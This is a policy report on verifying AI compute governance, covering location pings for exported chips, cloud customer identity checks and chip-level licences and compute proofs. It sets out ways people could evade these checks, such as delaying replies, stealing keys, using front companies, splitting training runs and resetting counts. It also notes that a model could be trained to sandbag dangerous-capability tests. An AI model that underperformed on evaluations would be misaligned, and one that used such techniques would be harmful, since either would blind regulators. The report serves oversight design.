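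**Facility inspection** means periodic audits or inventories at the site the exporter named. It needs no new technology, works for data centres with no internet connection, and lets a visitor count chips that are switched off. It is also expensive, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends saving site visits for high-risk exports. Video tours cost less, but an owner can stage them or fake them with AI. An inspection also only shows where the chips were that day. Epoch AI's list of smuggled chips includes a $120 million order large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff.

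**Company attestation** is a signed statement that every chip is accounted for. The draft accepts it only from companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries, and only if they keep continuous and secure control of the chips. This would suit an American cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia, because the company has a great deal to lose from lying to its own government, but Megaspeed could not use it. Being based in the United States does not guarantee honesty, as the Supermicro case shows if the charges are true.

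**Ping-based location** measures how quickly a chip answers a message. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. The signal has to travel there and back, and nothing travels faster than light, so:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

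Light covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal travelled at most 3,000 km in total, so the chip is within 1,500 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from one of them in 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 km. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 26 through fibre. A smuggler could not shorten that time by forwarding the message through a computer in Singapore, because the message would still have to reach the chip that holds the key.

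A smuggler can delay a chip's reply, though, so the check can prove that the chip is near a landmark server but never that it is far away. A 30-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore may come from a chip in China or from one in Johor behind a congested network. Moving the server to Hong Kong would not expose a chip in Shenzhen, since its owner could delay that reply as well.

The reply time to each landmark server limits the chip to a circle around that server, so with several servers the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. A Washington Examiner article points out that tampering enlarges the area where the chip could be, which looks suspicious. This suits an anti-smuggling rule that puts the burden of proof on the owner. An honest owner wants quick replies and can ask to repeat the test when there is less congestion, since the chip's distance hasn't changed.

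The choice between the two speeds matters near a border. The nearest corner of China is about 1,100 km from Tokyo. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Tokyo excludes China if the signal went through ordinary fibre, but not if it used a faster link, such as a chain of microwave towers. A careful inspector would use the speed of light and require a reply within 7 milliseconds. Every millisecond of delay from equipment on the route adds 150 km to the possible distance, so a good check needs landmark servers fairly close to the chips. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, puts the median accuracy of such checks at about 60 miles, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China.

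The main way to cheat a location check is to steal the chip's private key. Scher and Thiergart warn that another device near the landmark server could then sign in the chip's place, faking its location. They were considering cheating by governments, and thought chips would need better protection against tampering before a treaty could rely on such checks. A smuggling ring has fewer resources than a government and would have to extract the key from every chip it moved. IAPS argues that even a beatable check is useful against smugglers if it makes evasion costly enough.

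Chips that are switched off, in a warehouse or disconnected from the internet do not reply to location pings, so a missing reply can have an innocent explanation. Without a registry, missing replies would go unnoticed because nobody would know which chips should have replied. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore recommends pairing pings with a central registry.

### Whether the industry can do it

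IAPS estimated that a software-only system of pings would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that pings were the cheapest of the three options, Infobae reported, citing *MIT Technology Review*. Infobae adds that pings are also the hardest to evade. If both are right, a law that leaves the choice open gives companies little financial reason to avoid the strictest check. A company might still prefer to sign a statement for other reasons, and the draft would allow the Secretary to accept one from an American firm.

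The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. But that November, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, so the claim rests on the word of a supporter of the bill.

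In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026 it began requiring some cloud companies outside the United States to use the software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips, that the Commerce Department can use the results in audits and that Nvidia will also check sites after delivery.

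Nvidia has made a delay-based check a condition for some of its customers, so it is hard to argue that a ping is infeasible, at least for Nvidia. It is still unclear how well the software would resist an owner who wants to defeat it. It runs on the customer's own servers and sends data to a service that Nvidia manages, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. The paper describes it as a way for customers to prove compliance, and says it does not allow Nvidia to catch smugglers on its own. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said what happens to a company that refuses.

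The bill may also change. Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) begins with a government assessment of which mechanisms could work reliably. Early December press reports still described a duty to track chips, and several members of Congress wanted to attach it to the defence bill.

### An alarm, a list and an inventory

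The bill would give national-lead advocates a way to detect chip smuggling. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) complains that once advanced chips leave the country, "we have no idea where they go", and presents the bill as the remedy. The system would raise an alert only after a chip had moved or stopped responding, and it could not switch the chip off. Its value is that the government could then investigate and refuse the customer's next order. Foster plans a separate bill that would make chips check for a valid licence before they connect.

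Exporters would also benefit under the July 2025 draft, because if the government can see where chips are, it can approve larger shipments to more countries with less paperwork. A national-lead advocate who wants the world to build on American chips could support tracking for that reason alone.

A chip registry would give conditional-scaling advocates a list of who could train a regulated model. An owner of fewer than about 3,200 H100s cannot reach 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, even if every chip runs at its full 16-bit speed the whole time. A regulator could ignore these owners and ask the rest what they were training. This would provide part of the independent check that Ansari found missing from the European and American rules. The registry would expose a reported compute total that was impossibly small or large for the company's chips, but it could not confirm a total, because it does not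 record how heavily or for how long the chips were used. The ping adds less for this camp, because a domestic regulator usually knows where its own companies' large data centres are.

A chip registry would give pause advocates the start of an inventory for a treaty. Scher and Thiergart would locate every AI chip at one moment, through declarations and inspections, and then keep it under observation. They would follow chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors and cameras could do this with existing technology, if governments let them in. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every new chip goes straight into the registry, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, when the treaty starts.

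The treaty needs a complete list, because a list that missed a few large clusters could miss a training run that the treaty forbids. A smuggling alarm, by contrast, is worth having even if it misses half the smuggled chips, and a regulator mainly needs to know the largest owners.

### Undeclared compute

Under the bill, tracking starts when an exporter ships a chip or moves it within a foreign country. The record leaves out chips that American companies install at home and chips that Huawei makes in China. That is a sensible scope for an export law. But the record would be useless to California, because the state's largest developers could be missing from it. A Chinese negotiator would see an American record of what other countries own, which no government could use to check the United States.

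Chips exported before the law takes effect are another gap. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that a software update could add location checks to Nvidia chips already abroad. That may work for law-abiding owners, but a company using smuggled chips has no reason to install the update and can keep them off the internet. Regulators would still be unable to locate most of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates had reached China by the end of 2025. These chips will matter less as faster ones replace them, but enforcers of a treaty that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP would have to account for them for years.

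People who work on treaties use "undeclared compute" or "dark compute" for chips unknown to a regulator or to the parties to an agreement. Smuggled chips are only part of this. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and the rest belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more research could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. A million chips as fast as an H100 could form 5,000 clusters of 200, each able to break MIRI's proposed ceiling within months.

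Such clusters would not be easy to find from electricity records. The paper cites an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly what 100 H100s need. Millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power. Even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if its owner tried to hide it, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

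Using a registry to catch smuggling makes a treaty inventory even harder to complete, because Chinese companies that hold smuggled chips have good reason to hide them from the United States, and a treaty would need them to declare those chips. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so the owners may have little to fear at home, but declaring the chips would still give the United States evidence against their suppliers. A treaty inventory would probably need an amnesty, which national-lead advocates would find hard to accept while export controls remained in force.

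Even a complete registry with perfect location checks would show nothing about the work the chips do. Supporters present this as an advantage. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes one who says a delay-based check "would reveal nothing about what's going on inside the chip". That makes the check easier for cloud companies and their customers to accept. But conditional-scaling advocates still could not tell a training run from a chatbot service, and pause advocates could not tell whether anyone was breaking the treaty.

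The registry also would not show who was using the chips if the owner rented them out. The Korea Times, citing S&P Global, reports that Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data centre capacity in Johor. Chips there could respond to a server in Singapore within a couple of milliseconds and pass every location check while a company in Beijing trained a model on them.

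## Identity checks on cloud customers

Renting cloud computing lets a developer train a model on chips in another country without any hardware crossing a border. The developer opens an account with a cloud provider, uploads its code and training data, runs the job on the provider's machines and downloads the finished weights. It can then run the model on whatever chips it has in its own country.

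Unidentified cloud customers are a problem for all three camps, not only for supporters of export bans. A regulator that writes to the largest chip owners will reach Amazon but miss the start-up that trained on Amazon's chips. A treaty inspector could find all the declared chips in place while an unknown tenant used them for a forbidden training run.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, does not treat cloud services as exports. Cloud companies have relied on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026). One customer, TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, rented advanced Nvidia chips from the American company Oracle, according to *Безоблачно*, an article by the Russian trade publication ServerNews.

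Cloud know-your-customer rules require firms that rent out compute to identify their customers and report certain uses. The idea comes from banking, where governments use such checks against money laundering and terrorist financing.

### From sign-up to refusal

The most detailed American design is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule the Commerce Department proposed that January. Suppose a company in Singapore asks an American provider for 20,000 chips for five months.

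The provider would collect the company's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses it uses to access the account. It would collect these from every customer but would have to verify the identities of foreign customers only. It could choose its own methods, as long as they gave it a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The Bureau left out national identification numbers because it judged them too burdensome to verify.

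A company can hide the people behind it, so the provider would also identify the beneficial owners, the individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25% of it. They and anyone who later became an owner would go through the same checks as the person opening the account.

The provider would then have to notice if the Singapore company began training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The Bureau set no FLOP figure for this, but planned to publish technical conditions separately, possibly including an amount of compute, and to update them as the technology changed. A provider could not escape the duty by wilfully avoiding the facts, because the proposal counts that as knowledge.

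The provider would record what evidence the customer gave, how it checked that evidence and how it resolved any discrepancy. It would keep these records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. If the training run met the conditions, the provider would report the run's existence and the customer's identifying details to the Commerce Department.

This design makes limited use of refusal. A provider that could not verify a foreign customer might refuse the account, monitor it while trying again, or close it. But if the Singapore company proved who it was, it could go on training, and the government would know about it. The Commerce Secretary could separately restrict accounts for foreign people or countries linked to cyberattacks.

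### The size of the bill

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation. Each dollar in the hourly price of renting a chip therefore adds about $69 million to the customer's bill.

Rental prices change quickly, but the cost of buying a chip gives a rough idea of how low they can stay. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100. An owner who rented it out every hour for four years would have to charge about 89 cents an hour to recover that sum, before paying for electricity, buildings or staff. At that rate, the run would cost about $62 million. An owner with ageing or idle chips might accept less for a while, but the customer would still spend tens of millions of dollars, and a provider is unlikely to overlook an account of that size.

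A provider cannot work out the exact size of a run from the customer's bill, because it charges for hours and does not necessarily know the utilisation. At full utilisation, 28 million chip-hours would reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A cautious regulator would therefore ask for a report at 28 million chip-hours, and would receive reports on many customers who had not reached the FLOP threshold.

Some customers who use large amounts of computing would not be training anything. About 3,200 chips running all year use 28 million chip-hours, and a popular chatbot service could easily need that many. The Bureau's proposal would have made each provider describe the tools it used to detect training runs. Patterns of network traffic would help distinguish training from other uses, but a customer who wanted to hide a run could imitate some of the patterns those other uses produce.

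Lower thresholds make identity checks much weaker. A run at MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $620,000 at $0.90 per chip-hour. Many ordinary businesses spend that much on cloud services, so a pause treaty with a ceiling that low could not rely on providers to notice unusual spending. It would have to make them examine many ordinary customers.

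### Proposals without a law

The Commerce Department appears never to have finished its 2024 rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training reports, but the identity checks rested mainly on a January 2021 order about foreign hackers who rent American servers.

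In June 2026, House members Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a Cloud Security Act. It would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Such reports were probably not already compulsory, since the two members would otherwise have had little reason to propose voluntary ones.

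The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls, included steps against remote access to compute. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and stop enforcing it. National Law Review concluded at the time that no US export control would restrict renting out cloud compute once the rescission was official. According to the law firm Pillsbury, however, the rule was still legally in effect after a May 2026 decision by Congress's audit office, though it is not enforced.

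The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that cloud services for developers based in China may need a licence if the provider knows of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, as Kharon reported. The warning affects only providers that learn what their customers are doing, and a know-your-customer rule would require providers to ask.

The House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Representative Huizenga summarised the sponsors' argument as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access under export law. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under US jurisdiction, where the Secretary decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The department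 could then require a licence for such use, much as it does for shipping a chip. The bill does not itself require identity checks, but providers could hardly obey such licensing rules without them.

Representative Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill covers people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill's text lists no countries and applies to any foreign person, so a future Secretary could use it against a French developer if the required finding of risk were made.

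The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, described it as pending at the start of December. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contains three other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

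One of those measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips. In November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the White House had added provisions aimed at Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centres. The Korea Times reports the purpose of these provisions but not their wording, so it is unclear whether they would require providers to check customers' identities. It also cites a report that Nvidia had been among the strongest lobbyists against such curbs. As of early December, Congress had not enacted an identity check for cloud customers.

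### Whom the provider would look for

The American proposals mostly reflect the concerns of national-lead advocates. Providers would screen customers for nationality and ownership, which would matter more than the size of a training run. A Chinese company could need a licence for a modest cluster, while an American company could train the largest model in the world without anyone filing a report.

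Some supporters of the Remote Access Security Act share worries with the other camps. Baumgartner's examples of dangerous uses included training AI systems "that evade human oversight". But a system trained by an American developer could also evade oversight, and the bill would not cover it.

Conditional-scaling advocates need a check that is triggered by the amount of compute a customer uses and that covers American customers as well as foreign ones. When a customer neared the threshold, the provider would send the customer's name to a regulator, which would compare it with the list of developers that had already reported or arranged tests. The regulator would learn about a run from someone other than the developer, which current compute thresholds do not provide for. The provider would need to cut off only developers that ignored their duties.

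Al Ramiah and colleagues propose the version closest to the pause camp. They would require large cloud providers to verify the identity of anyone seeking compute above a threshold, obtain documents about the intended AI project, and confirm that the customer complies with safety rules. Providers would also deny unverified customers compute above the threshold, check names against sanctions lists, and log usage under each customer's identity.

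Their identity check would not by itself impose a pause, since a verified and approved customer could still exceed the threshold. A limit on everyone would come from the caps on computation they want built into chips, or from a licensing authority that approved nobody. A conditional-scaling regulator could run the same system with a longer list of approved customers, so a provider could use the same software under either policy.

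Agreeing on who receives the reports would be much harder than adding nationality to the form. Chinese customers would not want to describe their projects to the US Commerce Department, so a pause treaty that covered China would probably need an international body to collect the reports instead. American companies would then be sending that body details of their largest training runs, which many national-lead advocates would oppose.

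### Front companies and divided work

Front companies are most dangerous to the national-lead version, which depends on knowing who is really paying. Five investors who each held 20% of a customer would all fall below the 2024 proposal's ownership threshold. The substantial-control test could still cover whoever was in charge, but only if the provider found out who that was. A front company registered in Delaware would evade the checks more easily, because providers would not have to verify the identity of a customer they believed to be American. Some commenters told the Bureau that skilled hackers would evade identity checks altogether.

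The proposal would make providers ask customers where their money comes from. Explaining the source of a large sum is harder than supplying an email address, so this check should help more against a $62 million training run than against a hacker renting one server. It is no guarantee, since the front company in the Supermicro case allegedly handled $2.5 billion worth of servers, although people at the seller are accused of taking part.

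A developer can also divide a training run among providers. An unfinished run can be saved as a set of files, so the developer can stop, copy the files and continue with another provider. Ten providers sharing the 10²⁶ run would each sell about 7 million chip-hours, too few to reach the threshold even at full utilisation. Using several sites at once is harder because the chips must keep exchanging results, but Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind researchers trained large models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between sites.

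The remedy is to lower the reporting threshold and have one regulator add up the reports for each beneficial owner. To catch a run split ten ways, providers would have to report customers who used 2.8 million chip-hours. A customer running about 320 chips all year would reach that threshold, so the regulator would receive far more reports, mostly about harmless work. Adding up reports also fails if the developer uses a different front company with each provider. Conditional-scaling advocates could tolerate some evasion, because an established company with investors and customers has a lot to lose by hiding a model it means to sell. But a pause treaty has to catch developers who are willing to split runs and set up front companies.

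### Developers with their own data centres

Identity checks on cloud customers miss companies that train in their own data centres, because no outside provider can report them. Google, which rents out compute and also trains its own models, would be checking itself. A conditional-scaling regulator could close most of this gap domestically by combining provider reports with a registry of large chip owners. The gap is more serious for a pause treaty, because a government determined to break the agreement would probably use its own data centres.

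National-lead advocates worry more about foreign-owned data centres. The 2024 proposal would bind American providers and, through them, foreign companies that resell their services. Under its definition, the foreign subsidiary of an American provider does not count as an American provider. The proposal also would not cover an independent Malaysian company that rents out its own Nvidia chips.

The Remote Access Security Act avoids this problem because its controls apply to the chip, whoever owns the data centre. A Chinese customer using chips under American export controls could need a licence. The Commerce Department would still have to find out about the customer from a company in another country. Its strongest threat would be to withhold further chips, which it already plans to restrict for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The bill would not cover customers using Huawei chips.

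### Privacy and legal objections

The 2024 proposal would have required American cloud providers to keep identity and payment details for every customer, store them securely, and limit access to people who need them. The government might later ask to see these records. Commenters raised conflicts with European and Californian privacy law, and the Bureau replied that it had tried to write a rule consistent with American and international obligations. Others warned that the threat of restricted accounts would send foreign customers to foreign providers, so American firms would lose business and the government would lose information about those customers.

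The existence and size of a training run are often sensitive for AI developers because rivals would like to know them. The cloud provider already knows both, so the new risk comes from passing the information to a government office that might leak it or use it for another purpose.

In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Lawfare, 2024), Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio expect privacy rights to be an obstacle to compute governance in the United States. They ask who would do the verifying, how the verifiers would protect the information they collect, and whether exposing it to the government would violate personal privacy or companies' proprietary interests. They cite no provision of the Constitution, and they are mostly concerned with checks built into chips. They advise collecting very little, such as whether a training run has passed a compute threshold, and leaving the training data alone.

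A report based on billing records comes close to that standard, but Al Ramiah and colleagues want project documents, which go well beyond it. Banks already identify customers for the government under threat of heavy penalties, and they cite the $1.3 billion fine that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its checks. This makes it hard to object in general to private companies doing such work, though it does not settle how much a cloud provider may be required to disclose.

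Bernabei and colleagues also recall the 2016 dispute in which the FBI demanded Apple's help getting into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple challenged the FBI's legal right to make the demand, but the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court heard the case. That left unsettled whether a company can be forced to give that kind of help. Apple was resisting an order to defeat the security of its own product. Its argument would be more useful to a chipmaker ordered to build monitoring into its chips than to a cloud provider, which would be handing over records that it mostly keeps anyway.

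## Controls and proofs built into the chips

A company that trains in its own data centre has no cloud provider to report on it, but its chips carry out every step of the training. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip or server that reports on, proves or limits what that hardware does. It could work in any data centre, whoever runs it. Buyers are nervous about these mechanisms because whoever controls one has some control over their machines.

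### Reporting, proving and limiting

Reporting means that a chip keeps a signed record of its own work. Nvidia's H100 already has many of the parts. It records its floating-point operations, memory accesses and power use. It also holds secret keys fused in at manufacture, and checks at start-up that its firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, carries a valid signature. With these it can issue signed statements about how it is set up, called attestation. Ansari notes that the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through the firmware, so they would be poor evidence against an owner who wanted to cheat.

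A proof lets a developer show that it followed a rule without revealing its model. A regulator who received the full record of a training run would learn a great deal about how the company works, as would anyone who stole the record from the regulator. With a proof, the regulator receives only one signed claim, for example that a model took fewer than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

Limiting makes a chip slow down or stop unless a condition holds, such as having a valid licence or belonging to a small group of chips. An H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours, and large training runs normally depend on links like this. One idea that came out of a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security would restrict a chip to communicating at less than 1 gigabyte a second with anything outside an approved group. The owner could run any workload that fits within the group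 but could not easily join several groups into a training cluster.

New training methods that need less communication make this cap less useful. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to ten billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One run synchronised its sites only once every 38 minutes. Nobody knows yet whether these methods can keep up with the frontier.

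*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes the most ambitious proposal, flexHEG, which covers all three functions. It would seal each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small second processor, called the guarantee processor in later versions. Data and instructions would pass through this processor, which could record them, sign statements about them or block them. Authorised parties could update its software as the rules changed. If someone broke into the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of the secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses throughout the AI chip, permanently disabling it.

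Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a global halt, consider flexHEG still conceptual. They recommend working on licences and approved groups of chips alongside it, partly because those could reduce risks sooner.

### An operating licence from request to expiry

An operating licence is a signed digital message that a chip needs to keep working. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes several variants. Suppose a company owns the 20,000 chips from the earlier example and must license them every three months.

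The company sends the licensing authority a list of its chips and the evidence the rules require, such as the result of a safety audit. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a licence, which is a message naming the chips and an expiry date, signed with the authority's private key. The company can load the licence by any channel, so someone can carry it by hand into a data centre with no internet connection. Each guarantee processor checks the signature against a public key stored inside it and then lets its chip run, while a protected clock counts down to the expiry date.

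If no new licence arrives within three months, the guarantee processor blocks the chip. Ansari describes a milder scheme from the research organisation RAND, in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its performance. Petrie and colleagues also suggest a baseline ruleset, a short list of permitted uses that no authority can withdraw, such as running the chip in a small cluster.

The licence has to expire on its own because the owner controls what reaches the chip. An owner could block a message telling the chip to stop, but would gain nothing by blocking a renewal. Petrie and colleagues therefore call expiry the only reliable form of remote off-switch.

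The length of the licence determines how quickly the authority can act. If it decides to stop a company the day after a renewal, the chips will run for another three months. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but create more work for every honest operator. If a processor counts operating cycles instead of reading a clock, an owner can also leave chips idle and save the unused permission for later.

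On the example cluster, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 145 days, so the company would have to renew its three-month licence at least once before the run finished. A regulator could ask for test results at that point, which would suit conditional-scaling advocates. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 35 hours, so the company could complete about sixty of them under a single licence. A treaty with a ceiling that low would need a separate licence for each run, or chips that count the operations they perform.

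Representative Foster's planned licence bill would write a mechanism of this kind into US law. If he means an export licence, only the US government could sign it.

### A proof of training compute

Counting the operations behind one model is hard because thousands of chips pass intermediate results back and forth, so the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and returns a result labelled with the running total of 3,000. If chip A adds that total to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 operations, although only 3,000 took place.

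*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) avoids the double counting by keeping a separate entry for every chip. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a model took fewer than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer first switches all the chips off for long enough to clear their memory. Each guarantee processor then starts a new session with its count at zero. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches its whole log. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher number for any chip in both.

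In the two-chip example, chip A ends with 2,000 operations recorded under its own name and 1,000 under chip B's, which add up to the right total. The log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

A developer could still evade the count by training a model for months, saving it, and loading it into a new session as "training data", with the count back at zero. To prevent this, the guarantee processors would also record a hash of all incoming data, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. An auditor who had sampled the data and found it to be human-made could vouch for that fingerprint. Alternatively, the rules could require a long delay between registering a fingerprint and using the data. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at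 least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by chaining runs together.

When training ends, the processors add up the operations in the log and sign a certificate that gives the model's fingerprint and confirms that the total is below 10²⁵ operations. The regulator can check the signature without seeing the exact total, the training data or the model's design. The audit might also catch training on a rival model's answers (distillation), because those answers are not human-made data.

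A developer could obtain a correct certificate and still evade the threshold by training several smaller networks, each below it, and sending each question to whichever network handles it best. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be weaker than one large network, so a lower threshold could make up for some of the evasion.

A halt would also require evidence that nobody had carried out a forbidden run. Compute accounting, a method from Petrie and colleagues, requires an operator to explain how it used all of its chips' capacity, including idle time, so that none is left over for a secret run. The method covers only chips that carry the necessary equipment, so a treaty would still have to find undeclared chips.

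Conditional-scaling advocates may find another kind of proof more useful, in which the sealed hardware runs an evaluator's secret test on a developer's secret model and releases only the score. Engineers have prototyped this with the security features of existing chips. Petrie and colleagues also suggest hardware that halts training until the model has taken its test. But developers could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and nobody has a reliable way to rule that out while keeping the model private.

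Proofs of this sort cannot establish some facts, such as what a chip's owner intends to do with the results. A chip that searches software for security flaws does the same work whether its owner wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Fitting the equipment to existing chips

Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to build these functions into the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones at the frontier, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in all. They therefore looked for parts of an existing server that could perform them.

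The most promising place for these controls is the network card, which a server uses to exchange data with others. A replacement card that acts as a guarantee processor could count, encrypt or block the traffic, and a third party might be able to make it without the chip designer's help. A network tap, which only copies passing traffic, would be simpler. An inspector would learn little from it beyond the volume and timing of encrypted data, though even this helps to tell a training cluster from one that serves users.

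A device in a spare expansion slot might read the chip's memory, but a skilled owner could feed it false readings. A firmware update would need no new parts and could make existing chips require periodic licences. But the manufacturer would have to sign the update, and an attacker with physical access to the chip can sometimes defeat a signature check with a precisely timed jolt of voltage.

Servers that only run finished models need less supervision than those that can train new ones. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign particular models as safe, and that chips without an operating licence could run those and little else. Since inference takes up most AI compute, this could leave most of the world's chips working during a halt to training. Approval would be hard to withdraw if a signed model later proved dangerous.

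Retrofits matter most for an agreement with China. Chinese companies cannot buy the newest Nvidia chips, so the agreement would have to cover the older ones they already own, as well as chips from Huawei.

### What is ready

Some of these mechanisms are much closer to ready than others, and policy proposals often ignore the differences. Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy sorted 20 mechanisms into four groups. The table gives the main examples.

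| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; rough power monitoring; physical inspection; export controls |
| Near-term: engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers; software location checks; chip registries; attestation with current commercial features |
| Needs research: plausible, no working prototype | FLOP counting inside the chip; proof-of-training records; flexHEG proofs; off-switches; licences that the chip enforces |
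| Speculative: a concept only | Training runs that need several governments' signatures to start; networking caps inside the chip |

Proof-of-training records are an alternative to flexHEG. A developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals and lists the data used between saves. An inspector picks a few stretches of the training, repeats them, and checks that the results match the saved copies. Researchers have proposed doing this on computers that both sides trust, but they have not yet shown that the method is secure or efficient enough for a frontier run.

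Ansari lists six core mechanisms for verifying a multilateral treaty: FLOP counting inside the chip, proof-of-training records, flexHEG proofs, off-switches, physical inspection and supply-chain controls. The first four still need research. The last two are largely available and don't depend on anything inside the chip. A treaty signed in the next few years would therefore have to rely on people visiting data centres and factories.

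A regulator can oversee its own country's companies with billing records, identity checks and the power to make cloud providers refuse service. Conditional-scaling advocates therefore have the least need for new hardware, as long as they are content to govern one country at a time.

Ansari alone assigned the ratings, based on the published literature, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress than they have published. But some "deployable" tools work only with cooperative owners. One classifier recognised AI training across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but nobody has tested it systematically against an owner who disguises the work.

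### The closing window

Ansari argues that research has to start soon because governments can require new functions in chips only while few companies make them. Ansari adopts an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to spread. If work began in April 2026, both stages would be finished between late 2031 and 2034. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, governments lose the ability to require new functions around 2032, so only the fastest schedule would finish in time. In the optimistic scenario, they lose it around 2036, late enough for even the slowest schedule.

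These dates are scenarios, and the argument combines three trends of unequal strength. The spread of chipmaking does not yet show in the market figures, since TSMC's share is still growing and Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. Better algorithms and training over slow connections are more worrying, because they would make the mechanisms less useful even if TSMC made every AI chip.

If China built its own chip supply, the United States could no longer force a licence check onto Chinese data centres. But a treaty that included China would not depend on that leverage, because Beijing could order its own chipmakers to comply. The main problem for the treaty would be having more factories to inspect.

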